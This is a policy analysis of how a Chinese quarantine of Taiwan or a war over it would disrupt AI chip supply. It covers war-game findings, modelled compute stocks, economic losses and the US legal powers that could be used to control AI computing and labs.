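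China also held a very large, unannounced exercise in early November 2026. A senior Taiwanese security official said that China had at one point massed more than 100 vessels in the region, more than in Justice Mission 2025, and appeared to be rehearsing a blockade, among other things. According to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), the official compared it to a robber who points a gun at a bank teller from inside a coat pocket to avoid setting off the alarm. China said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises not directed at any country.

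Other figures for November are less alarming. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan, the most in any month of 2026 but 27 percent fewer than in November 2025. There were none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. The coast guard patrolled east of the island twice that month.

The diplomatic signals were also mixed. In a major speech on 12 November, Xi Jinping urged peaceful "reunification" and did not mention force. The United States announced no arms sale to Taiwan that month, and no allied warship sailed through the strait. In the local elections, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of the 22 mayor and county head posts, up from five. According to *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026), this makes the party more likely to win the national elections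 in 2028. Beijing might then conclude that waiting will not bring Taiwan closer to unification.

In August 2026, Taiwan's navy and coast guard held their first joint drill to practise escorting a merchant ship through a blockade, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026).

### What the CSIS war games found

The CSIS games are set in 2028 and use "blockade" for every level of Chinese pressure. China declares a zone around Taiwan and orders ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Each side has four levels of escalation. China's are boarding by the coast guard, the use of submarines and mines, open attacks on shipping, and a wider war. The other side's range from Taiwan defending only its own waters to American strikes on the Chinese mainland.

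In 21 of the 26 games, CSIS staff held both sides at chosen levels of escalation and simulated 20 weeks. A computer model calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy. In the other five games, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, played for three to five simulated weeks and were free to escalate or negotiate.

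Two of those five games reached the highest level, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Naval forces exchanged fire in all five, as Defense News noted. Most players were reluctant to escalate, but they made small moves to signal resolve, and their opponents responded. The games suggest that a crisis short of war might not stay that way for long. The results can't be read as a 40 percent chance of a wider war, though, especially since the designers told players not to imitate what real governments would do.

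Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade if China used only its coast guard. In scenarios where China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, about 40 percent of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost. American convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses of ships and lives.

Cancian and his colleagues also modelled a total blockade to show how long Taiwan's stocks would last. They assumed that Taiwan started with enough natural gas for 12 days, coal for 45 days and oil for 146 days.

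| Week | Fuel that has run out | Electricity, compared with before the blockade | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Nearly normal | Continues |
| 3 | Natural gas | 73% | Continues, while most other manufacturing halves |
| 9 | Coal | 24% | Stops |
| 21 | Oil | 17% | Stopped |

If electricity falls to about 20 percent of its normal level, all manufacturing stops and only emergency services have power. This is an extreme case, since some supplies got through in every war game. With two more weeks of fuel and a rationing plan ready, Taiwan could still make chips at half the normal rate in week 12.

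The model may overstate Taiwan's electricity supply because it includes the country's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025, removing about 6 percent of generating capacity. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, severe cuts began in week 3 and most economic activity stopped in week 7. Taiwan's real position is probably somewhere between the original model and this variant.

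### A quarantine that nobody admits to

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, looked at milder pressure in a 2025 exercise called "Energy Siege". It had teams for China, Taiwan, the United States and Japan, and a fifth team for Australia, Britain and the European Union. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes how the China team began with a "shadow" quarantine. Coast guard ships patrolled in rotation while officials quietly pressed Qatar, a major gas supplier, to delay deliveries. The team also spread rumours of blackouts and interfered with the computers that control Taiwan's grid.

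Taiwan's team warned important customers that the pressure could cause chip shortages. The warning might have won support abroad, but it risked making Taiwan look like an unreliable supplier, and Beijing could call it economic hostage-taking. The American players, who played a Trump-style administration, thought they could arrange replacement gas within 24 to 72 hours, and wanted long-term Taiwanese investment in American strategic industries in return. No team directly challenged China.

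In the second scenario, the United States intervened more forcefully, and the China team privately threatened to blacklist companies that supported American operations or cut them off from Chinese markets. A chipmaker with Chinese customers might hesitate to help Washington without a legal order it could use as an excuse.

We can't infer from a single exercise how real governments would behave, but this one suggests a plausible reason for a slow response. Each government could treat the problem as a gas contract, a computer fault or a chance to make a deal.

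### How chip production would fail

Chip factories need continuous electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. According to FDD, gas supplies almost half of the island's electricity and coal another 30 percent. FDD expects the loss of nearly all gas imports to halve the grid's capacity, whereas Cancian's model shows a fall of only 27 percent. Part of the gap probably arises because the model includes a nuclear plant and moves coal and gas from other uses to power stations.

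Chemicals and gases for chipmaking are light enough to fly in, but some are hazardous, so civilian aircraft would need waivers from safety rules or military aircraft would have to carry them. Finished chips also leave Taiwan by air. If China closed the airspace, exports would stop while the factories still had power. If it interfered only with ships, AI companies might receive chips almost normally for several weeks while Taiwan's fuel ran down.

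China might also let its own trade with Taiwan continue, because its manufacturers need Taiwanese chips. China supplies 37 percent of Taiwan's non-energy imports. If that trade continued, American buyers could be competing for a shrinking supply of chips with Chinese companies whose shipments China let through.

#### Homes or factories

When the gas ran out, Taiwan's government would have to decide who kept electricity. In Cancian's model, the government protects chip production until shortages threaten public health and safety. When Taiwan has 40 percent of its normal electricity, the government cuts the electronics industry to 56 percent of its usual supply to keep homes powered. At 20 percent, the industry gets only 8 percent.

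The modellers chose those priorities, and Taiwan might choose others. Taipower, a state-owned company under the Ministry of Economic Affairs, owns the grid. Taiwan's Energy Administration Act lets the ministry draw up rationing rules in a shortage, with the cabinet's approval. For broader measures, the president can issue an emergency decree with the cabinet's agreement, but it lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within 10 days. Opposition parties hold a majority in the legislature, so President Lai Ching-te could not count on keeping factories running at the expense of homes for long.

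Taiwan has strong reasons to protect its chip industry, which earns money for imports, employs many people, and gives foreign governments a reason to help. But long blackouts at home could weaken the public's will to resist, as Beijing would intend. Rumours that the government was sacrificing hospitals for American AI companies would be easy to spread. Cancian recommends expanding advance plans for dividing up supplies, because improvising would undermine trust in the government.

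The decision about who gets electricity would matter a great deal to American labs, but they would have no say in it. Washington could offer natural gas, money or naval escorts in return for chips, but it has no legal power to tell Taipower which customers to supply.

#### The Hormuz disruption

The Iran war tested part of this system in 2026 by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route that Qatari gas takes to Taiwan. In July, Taiwan's economics ministry said that the island's semiconductor supply chain had never been completely interrupted, according to TechNews (2026). Taiwan therefore seems able to withstand trouble on one important route. However, it could still buy gas from Australia or the United States, whereas a quarantine could stop tankers from every country.

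The ministry was replying to Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel. He had warned that a complete loss of Taiwan's energy supply could hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression did, and that a chip factory usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal after a shutdown. The ministry answered that Taiwan has a mature, tightly connected industry that recovered quickly after several major earthquakes, according to Ho (2026), a reporter for the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia.

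The earthquakes are good evidence that Taiwanese engineers can restart factories quickly. They are weaker evidence about a blockade, because fuel and chemicals kept arriving after each earthquake. Gelsinger's estimate matters most for a crisis that ends early. If the factories stopped in week 9 and China lifted the blockade at the end of week 12, normal production might not return until about week 25.

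### The first twelve weeks

Suppose China's coast guard starts turning back some gas tankers, but flights continue and nobody fires a shot. The sequence below illustrates how government control might begin, though a real crisis could move faster or stop at any point.

In the first two weeks, insurers raise premiums and some shipowners cancel voyages to Taiwan. Chips keep leaving by air, but buyers try to bring deliveries forward. TSMC's most advanced lines are already full, so the rush produces no extra chips. It mainly raises prices and favours the companies with the most cash. Cloud providers become reluctant to rent out spare computing power that they may soon need themselves.

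Disputes then begin over chips already in production or transit. An American company's order might be a half-finished wafer, a finished die waiting for packaging, or an accelerator on its way to a server factory. Contracts differ on when ownership passes to the buyer and who bears the loss if a delivery fails. Where American commercial law applies, a seller that cannot supply everyone must usually divide what it has fairly among its customers. A company that has paid in advance will probably think it fair to be supplied first.

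By the third or fourth week, Taiwan is running out of natural gas and has begun to ration electricity. The US Commerce Department asks companies to report their inventories and orders, much as it did in 2021, but with a much shorter deadline. The Pentagon starts to put priority ratings on orders for servers and accelerators, which it can do without a declaration of war if Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force. These orders mostly affect chips that have already left Taiwan.

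The government could next use the act's rule against hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may stockpile more of it than they reasonably need or buy it up to resell above the market price. President Trump used this power for medical supplies in March 2020. It would be harder to apply to AI, because a cloud company such as Microsoft or Google can reasonably claim to need 100,000 accelerators if it is building several large data centres. The rule would work better against brokers.

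Export licences could affect the largest buyers more. The Commerce Department can already require a licence to send advanced chips abroad, and its rules cover many chips made in Taiwan with American technology. Officials could free up chips for American customers by delaying licences for a data centre in the Gulf. China did something similar with Nexperia, and its slow licensing worked almost like a ban.

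A company might object that these licences exist for security and foreign policy, and that the government may not use them simply to keep scarce goods at home. Officials could instead use the government's allocation power under the Defense Production Act, as they did in April 2020 to hold back exports of masks and gloves.

Between weeks 5 and 8, officials have to decide whether new accelerators should go to the armed forces, to a few leading labs or to whoever pays most. They might avoid a formal decision by asking the big cloud companies to settle the allocation among themselves under a voluntary agreement.

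In weeks 9 to 12, the outcome depends on how much coal and gas has reached Taiwan. If almost none has, chip production stops and the government faces a much longer shortage. If half the ships are getting through, the factories may still be working, and officials could be controlling the chip supply to prevent a collapse that has not happened.

### Would ambiguity delay government control?

Washington would probably respond slowly. A president who declared an emergency might frighten the markets and seem to accept that a confrontation with China had begun. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, said at the CSIS launch that it would be hard to build a coalition against a blockade, because many countries would not see a threat to their own security. Companies would also argue that the trouble might pass, as they did successfully during both recent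 chip shortages, when Washington chose not to ration chips.

A quarantine would also create less military demand for AI than a war. The armed forces would want help with planning and intelligence, but they would not be losing ships every day. Without that urgency, the government would find it difficult to justify taking computing power from an AI lab.

The opposite argument is that ambiguity would let the government gain control without anyone having to defend it. Officials could begin with a questionnaire and a few delayed licences, then add priority orders. Each step would be small and lawful, and none would need a vote in Congress. Companies that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to cooperate. The terms might also stay secret, as they did for Starshield, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a request had become an instruction. Tang and Shen describe a similar process at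 sea, where each radio call seems minor but helps establish a new authority.

We think ambiguity would probably delay the more intrusive measures and speed up the milder ones. A president would find it hard to requisition a data centre in response to Chinese coast guard inspections of ships' papers. Priority orders and export licences would be much easier to use because officials already handle them every day. The main exception would be an incident with deaths, such as the sinking of an American merchant ship, which could quickly turn a shortage into an open emergency.

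Congress could make it harder for the government to act quietly by passing H.R. 7688, which would require a declared emergency at least for civilian rationing. The White House might be trying to avoid such a declaration during a quarantine.

### If the pressure eases

China could quickly relax a quarantine by telling its coast guard to stop turning ships back. Cancian and his colleagues suggest offering Beijing ways to claim success, such as international observers in Taiwan's customs houses. If China did relax the quarantine, gas tankers could return and the case for rationing chips would weaken.

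Some controls would probably outlast the quarantine. Buyers would still be waiting for late orders, and any factory that had stopped would need months to recover. Officials would also have learned which companies held the most computing power and would want to keep that information up to date. Priority orders would end once firms filled them, but export licensing rules would stay in force until repealed.

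Whether American controls outlasted the crisis would depend largely on how it ended. If China withdrew its ships and dropped its claim to inspect traffic, governments could treat the episode as a scare. If the patrols continued and shipping companies got used to reporting to them, China could tighten the inspections again whenever it wanted. American officials would then have a reasonable argument for keeping the controls, even though chips were arriving normally.

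## What a Taiwan war would do to the supply of AI computing

If a quarantine of Taiwan turned into a war, most new AI chips would stop reaching data centres, but the chips already there would keep running. Taiwan's chip factories might close within days, whereas a blockade would slow them down gradually. Missiles could damage the factories, cyberattacks could cut their power, and engineers might stay at home during the attacks. The harm to AI companies would depend on how fast they would have grown without the war.

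### Installed chips and new chips

We can estimate the effect with a simple model. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit explained in *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. One H100-equivalent is the theoretical peak computing speed of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of that year at 2.96 million, or 65.5 percent of the total. That implies the main chip companies together shipped about 4.5 million. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

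If sales kept to that trend in 2026, they would reach about 11 million in the last quarter and bring the cumulative total to 53 million. That is 2.65 times the total a year earlier, close to the 2.6-fold annual growth that Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. New chips take roughly three months to install, so about 42 million would be running at the end of 2026, and the 11 million sold in the last quarter would not yet be installed.

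For the share of production that would survive a war, we start from WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. This briefing estimates that Taiwan made about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6 percent, the United States 3 percent and China 1 percent. The full list of assumptions is:

- War cuts off Taiwan on 1 January 2027, and its factories deliver nothing for two years.
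- Without a war, quarterly sales would keep growing 2.5-fold a year.
- After the cutoff, worldwide sales fall to 10 percent of their pre-war level and stay there.
- All 11 million waiting chips reach their buyers, and every chip takes one quarter to install.
- About 5 percent of installed chips fail or retire each year. This figure is our guess.

Each quarter, the stock of installed chips loses 1.25 percent of its chips and gains those sold in the previous quarter. In the first three months of the war, it loses about half a million of its 42 million chips and gains the 11 million that were waiting to be installed, which brings it to 53 million. After that, it gains about 1.1 million chips and loses about 0.7 million each quarter.

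| Installed compute, millions of H100-equivalents | At the cutoff | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 42 | 66 | 104 | 261 |
| Cutoff, 25% of sales survive | 42 | 55 | 59 | 67 |
| Cutoff, 10% of sales survive | 42 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| Cutoff, no sales survive | 42 | 52 | 51 | 48 |

After six months in the 10 percent case, the world has four-fifths of the compute it would otherwise have had. That share falls to about half after a year and about a fifth after two years. Installed compute still rises by a quarter in the first three months. A short war would therefore do AI companies much less harm than a long one, although prices would jump at once because buyers would expect the shortage.

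The outcome after a cutoff depends most on how many chips factories outside Taiwan can still deliver, so the table varies that number. The 25 percent case follows Bloomberg Economics (2026), which assumes that a war would cut the output of advanced electronics outside China by 75 percent. If chip sales fell to about 6 percent of their level before the cutoff, they would be just enough to replace chips that fail.

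Doubling the assumed failure rate lowers the 24-month figure in the 10 percent case from 56 million to 51 million. The waiting chips are a bigger uncertainty, because some would be in Taiwanese server factories when the war began. If none of them got out, the figure would be 46 million.

The no-war figures are the most speculative. Epoch AI warns that investment may not keep growing so fast after 2026. If sales stayed at 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the world would have 124 million after two years instead of 261 million, still more than twice as many as in the 10 percent case. Epoch AI's sales estimates could also be about 50 percent too high or too low, so the ratios between the rows are more reliable than the totals.

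Labs could still make progress with a fixed number of chips, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. But even in peacetime, demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

### What factories outside Taiwan could still make

Even 10 percent might be an overestimate for the first months. American companies could not count on China's 1 percent, and the Arizona factory might be unable to get its wafers packaged if it still relied on Taiwan for that step. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but Nvidia and its suppliers would have to adapt products designed around TSMC's method. If Arizona's chips could not be packaged, only South Korea's 6 percent would be left, about enough to replace chips that fail.

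The share of AI chips made outside Taiwan could rise later. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62 percent, well below its share of AI chips, because Samsung and Intel make many advanced processors for phones and PCs. A government could order them to switch some of those production lines to AI accelerators. If all the remaining 38 percent went to AI chips, our model would give 77 million H100-equivalents after two years. That is an upper limit, because a chip designed for TSMC's process needs a redesign before another foundry can make it, which usually takes a year or more.

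American factories also depend on imported materials and equipment. More than 5 percent of the materials and equipment US chipmakers buy come from China, as do about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). Even a small share matters, because a missing gas or chemical can stop a production line just as a missing machine can. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that American self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic. It recommends mineral reserves and backup suppliers that chipmakers have already tested, both of which need to be in place before a war.

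Replacing Taiwan's factories would take at least two to three years even in a crash programme, and more realistically five, according to *Annexation of Taiwan*, a study for Rice University's Baker Institute (Collins and Erickson, 2024). The new plants would need suppliers of wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and rare gases, as well as thousands of skilled workers. Our two-year model therefore leaves out new factories unless they are already nearly finished.

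#### If the war spread to Korea

A war in Korea could stop AI chip production almost everywhere, because AI chips depend on memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make mostly in South Korea. A war over Taiwan might spread to Korea if North Korea took advantage of the crisis or if China attacked American bases in the South. Micron could not easily fill the gap, because it has important factories in Taiwan. The result would be close to the scenario in the bottom row of the table.

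If South Korea stayed out of the war and could keep shipping, its memory makers would still lose the main outlet for their high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging lines, and unsold chips would pile up. They could switch some production back to ordinary memory, which was very scarce in 2026, but phone and PC makers would by then be short of Taiwanese processors and so would need less of it.

### The wider economic loss

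Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of its output. The estimate combines three kinds of damage:

- **Chips.** Manufacturers that use chips cut production in line with their supply. Outside China, output falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in other industries that use chips, such as cars. In China the shortfall is 30 percent, because the country stops exporting its own older types of chip. Tables of trade between industries then show how much business suppliers lose, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers.
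- **Trade.** The United States and China stop trading with each other, American allies put 50 percent tariffs on China, and ports across East Asia lose capacity.
- **Finance.** Uncertainty in the markets rises about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

For each industry, the model counts only the larger of the chip and trade losses, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. It estimates that South Korea would lose 23 percent of its output, Japan 14.7 percent, China 11 percent and the United States 6.6 percent. The researchers assumed a 40 percent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars, rather than calculating it.

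The chip assumption is the most questionable. Factories with large stocks could keep running for a while, but others might stop completely for lack of a single part. If all production that uses chips halted, the loss would exceed 15 percent of world output. The main estimate also leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals. It assumes the conflict lasts a year, although the researchers think a few months is plausible.

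Collins and Erickson reached a similarly grim conclusion in 2024 from comparisons with past disasters rather than a model of their own. They expected losses at least as large as those of the 2007–09 financial crisis and possibly worse than those of the Second World War, when world output fell by 6 percent between 1944 and 1945. They pointed out that America had idle factories to use in the 1940s but has no comparable spare capacity in chips. They also argued that the losses would compound, because better computers help engineers design the next ones.

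These comparisons show the possible scale, but they do not isolate the effect of losing chips, because the world war also destroyed cities and killed tens of millions of people. We put more weight on the Bloomberg estimate because readers can check its assumptions. It is harder to assess a classified industry report that, according to TechSpot, projects a shock on the scale of the Great Depression.

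The economic damage could weaken AI labs as much as the chip shortage would. American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a war could cause a crash worse than its model allows for. Such a crash could push labs towards a government rescue with conditions attached, like the one jhallard imagined.

### Would China or the United States lose more?

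China's economy would suffer more than America's, though the same is not true for AI. China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It is more exposed even if, as Bloomberg assumes, China would lose a smaller share of its chips, because factories that use chips make up much more of its economy.

The United States would lose far more growth in AI computing than China but keep a large lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If those shares apply to the 42 million chips in our model, the United States would start the war with about 30 million and China with about 4 million.

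China's own production would do little to close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory until export controls tightened (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025). Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and that supply would also shrink if Taiwan stopped making chips.

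If the United States got no new chips while Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate of just under a million H100-equivalents a year, the United States would still have more than five times as much compute as China after two years. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that China is better placed. It cites Beijing's ban on big Chinese technology companies buying Nvidia chips as evidence that China was becoming less vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan while the United States was not. The article may be right about the trend, but at Huawei's current output China would need many years to catch up.

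A tabletop exercise by the think tank RAND, with officials and representatives of industries that use chips, found no good short-term response to the loss of Taiwan's chip production. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that the countries best able to withstand such a loss would have the advantage. A country's ability to hold out may depend as much on politics as on its chip supply, because American voters might tolerate less hardship than China's leaders could impose on their own people.

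### Do chips make war more or less likely?

Some analysts think the AI race gives Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* suggests that China's leaders might accept a global depression if a takeover gave them a lasting advantage in AI. In our model, however, a war would stop the United States from pulling further ahead but would leave its existing lead in place. If Beijing feared that American labs were a few months from a decisive breakthrough, cutting off new chips would probably come too late. The motive makes more sense if Beijing expects the race to last for years.

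Others argue that dependence on chips deters war. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the total amount of trade matters less than whether a country depends on something it cannot replace. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as well as Japanese chemicals and American design software. If China seized the factories, those suppliers could refuse to support them, and China would not be able to keep them running for long.

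The difficulty of running TSMC is a good argument against invading Taiwan to capture its factories. It would not deter a government that mainly wanted to deny the chips to America, since idle or ruined factories would serve that purpose. But China's own industry would lose Taiwanese chips too, and the economic damage may deter China more than the difficulty of running TSMC.

Collins and Erickson describe how China might get the factories intact by quarantining Taiwan, then lifting the quarantine in return for a controlling stake in TSMC. The island would remain independent in name only. The engineers would stay and TSMC would keep making chips, but Beijing could reserve the best for Chinese companies or make foreign buyers accept political conditions. The suppliers could cut TSMC off, but this would also hurt their own countries, and Beijing might bet that they would hesitate. American labs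 would then depend on a rival government for new chips, and Washington would have no war to justify emergency controls at home.

A third view is that chips are not Beijing's main concern. The Council on Foreign Relations article on Taiwan and the AI race notes that China's leaders wanted unification long before modern AI. It also reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. That would be an odd policy for a government planning to take over TSMC, though it would prepare China for a war that closed its factories.

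We find the third view the most convincing explanation of why China might attack. Bloomberg Economics likewise thinks the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently. Chips could still influence the timing of an attack, or whether China chooses a blockade or an invasion.

### Existing data centres as the prize

After a cutoff, almost any large gain in computing power for one user would be a loss for someone else. Installed chips, and control over who uses them, would become much more valuable.

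Most of that power would belong to cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. A government would find it easier to deal with these owners than to take over individual sites, because more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, some unfinished, account for only about 27 percent of the world's compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

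A government could also find a lot of compute without taking any from the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for other tasks, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show social media users. Switching some of those systems to military work would cost their owners money, but it would not slow the training of frontier models. But the labs' share was growing, so this reserve may be smaller by the time a war starts.

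A chip shortage would leave labs that rent their computing in a weak position. Google supplies chips to Anthropic and also competes with it through Google DeepMind, so Google would have a reason to keep scarce chips for itself when a contract ended. Anthropic has also rented a data centre from xAI, another competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. A government could help or punish a lab through the company that supplies its computing. Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic would have been far more dangerous during a shortage, because a lab that lost its cloud provider might not find another.

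The labs would also have some leverage. When nobody can buy more chips, the main way to get more from AI is to use existing chips better, and most of the people who know how to do that work at the labs. A cloud company with a million idle accelerators would still need a good model to run on them. We therefore expect that Washington would negotiate with cloud companies and labs together, but would start with the cloud companies if it needed computing power quickly.

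## Which powers the United States could use over AI in a Taiwan war

In a war over Taiwan, the US government could quickly give its own work priority for AI computing. With more effort, it could ration computing nationwide, but taking over an AI lab would be much harder. Several old laws let a president seize property in wartime, but Congress wrote them for munitions plants, radio stations and telephone cables. No president has used them on an AI company, so we can only predict what they would allow.

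### What the government would want

The armed forces and intelligence agencies would want computing power for planning and cyber operations, and early access to the newest models. Officials would also want to keep technical advances secret, protect data centres and staff from sabotage, and stop China from using American AI. Ordinary contracts would achieve much of this.

| Aim | Least forceful measure likely to work | If that fails |
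|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rent it from cloud companies | Priority orders, then allocation |
| The newest models | Contracts for early access | A priority order for an existing model |
| Secrecy | Security terms in contracts | Export controls on sharing technical details with foreigners |
| Protection of sites and staff | Warnings, advice and guards, with the owner's consent | Security conditions on all defence work |
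| Denial to China | Export licences | Sanctions under emergency law |

Secrecy would be the hardest control to impose. Except for nuclear secrets, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it could not classify a lab's training methods just because they were useful in a war.

The government can issue a secrecy order for an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, an order normally lasts a year and can be renewed. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting stops, and one in force during a declared emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. These orders apply only to patent applications, so they would not cover a training method that a lab keeps as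 a trade secret.

### Powers that open in an emergency

Elizabeth Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not from the Constitution. Her organization, the Brennan Center, has identified 136 statutory emergency powers, each with its own conditions. A president may be able to use 123 of them after declaring a national emergency, and the other 13 require Congress to declare one.

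A president could invoke emergency powers before American forces start fighting. Roosevelt proclaimed a "limited" national emergency on 8 September 1939, days after Germany invaded Poland and more than two years before the United States entered the war. Fletcher (2022) notes in *Roosevelt's "Limited" National Emergency* that the proclamation did not identify the powers it was meant to activate. Since the National Emergencies Act of 1976, presidents have had to name the laws they are using.

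| Law | What must happen first | What the president could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act | A firm refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for military goods | Take over the plant and run it |
| Industrial mobilization law | War has begun or is imminent, and a firm refuses an order | Take over a plant that can make arms or military supplies |
| Communications Act, radio | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency | Close, use or control radio stations |
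| Communications Act, wire | The president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States | Close, use or control cable facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | Block, compel or forbid dealings in property with a foreign interest |

### Seizing a plant that refuses an order

The Selective Service Act lets the president order goods from any firm able to make them and set the deadline, even without a war. The power covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. If the firm refuses or fails to deliver, the government may immediately take possession of the plant but must pay a fair rent. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to three years.

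For an order of more than $25 million, however, the president must notify Congress and wait for 60 days of its session, during which either house can reject the order. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house cannot veto executive action this way, so it is unclear how much of this restriction a court would enforce. The restriction would matter for AI because $25 million buys very little computing. If renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour, an order for 300,000 of them would cost $14.4 million a day and exceed the limit on the second day.

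The industrial mobilization law in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has no waiting period. It allows the government to place compulsory orders once war has begun or is imminent, and the head of the department placing the order decides what price is reasonable.

Either law could work well against a chip or server factory. A data centre's owner could argue that both laws cover only goods, that computing is a service, and that a data centre doesn't manufacture anything. We think the owner would probably win. The government would have a better chance if it ordered a copy of a trained model, because a judge might accept that a model is a product.

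### Is a data centre a communications facility?

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in American law to an "internet kill switch". Its power over radio is easier to use than its power over wire communications. Six months before Pearl Harbor, the Justice Department advised in its *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Office of Government Reports* (1941) that the president could already take over radio stations because of the national emergency. The same power would probably extend to Starlink's ground stations in the United States.

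The law did not cover cables until 26 January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, when Congress added them. The bill, printed in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set's *Powers of President—Wire Communications Systems*, let any department use or control a cable facility if it paid just compensation. Roosevelt then ordered the department using a facility to work out the payment, and let a communications board return facilities to their owners.

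Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the power over cables must end within six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner. Compensation follows the same 75 percent rule as the Defense Production Act's lapsed requisition title.

Whether section 706 extends to a data centre depends on the word "incidental". The *Communications Act 1934* defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". A building full of routers clearly qualifies, but in an AI data centre the transmission is incidental to the computing. The government could use section 706 to cut a data centre's connections or give military traffic priority, but we doubt that a court would let it take the chips.

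### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 would be the obvious tool for denying AI to China. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would easily count as the unusual and extraordinary foreign threat the act requires, and the president could then forbid American companies to sell computing or access to models to anyone in China. If American forces were fighting, the act would also let the government confiscate property belonging to countries or organizations that took part in the hostilities.

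The act would be harder to use to control an American lab, because it covers only dealings in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. Government lawyers might argue that foreigners have an interest in almost everything a lab does because some of its investors and customers are foreign. The Supreme Court made that argument riskier in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They described the act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and an order requiring a lab to serve the Pentagon first would not fit either description.

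The government could argue that an AI order differs from a tariff because IEEPA expressly lets the president "direct and compel" some transactions but never mentions tariffs. The Court also left open what powers a president might have in wartime without any statute. Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine, but those three rejected any emergency exception to it. We expect courts would uphold sanctions on China but resist attempts to use IEEPA as a general mobilization law.

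A lab could also challenge some of the sanctions. The act exempts informational materials, and in 2020 judges relied on this exemption when they blocked a ban on TikTok. A lab might argue that its chatbot's answers are exempt too.

### What Congress could add

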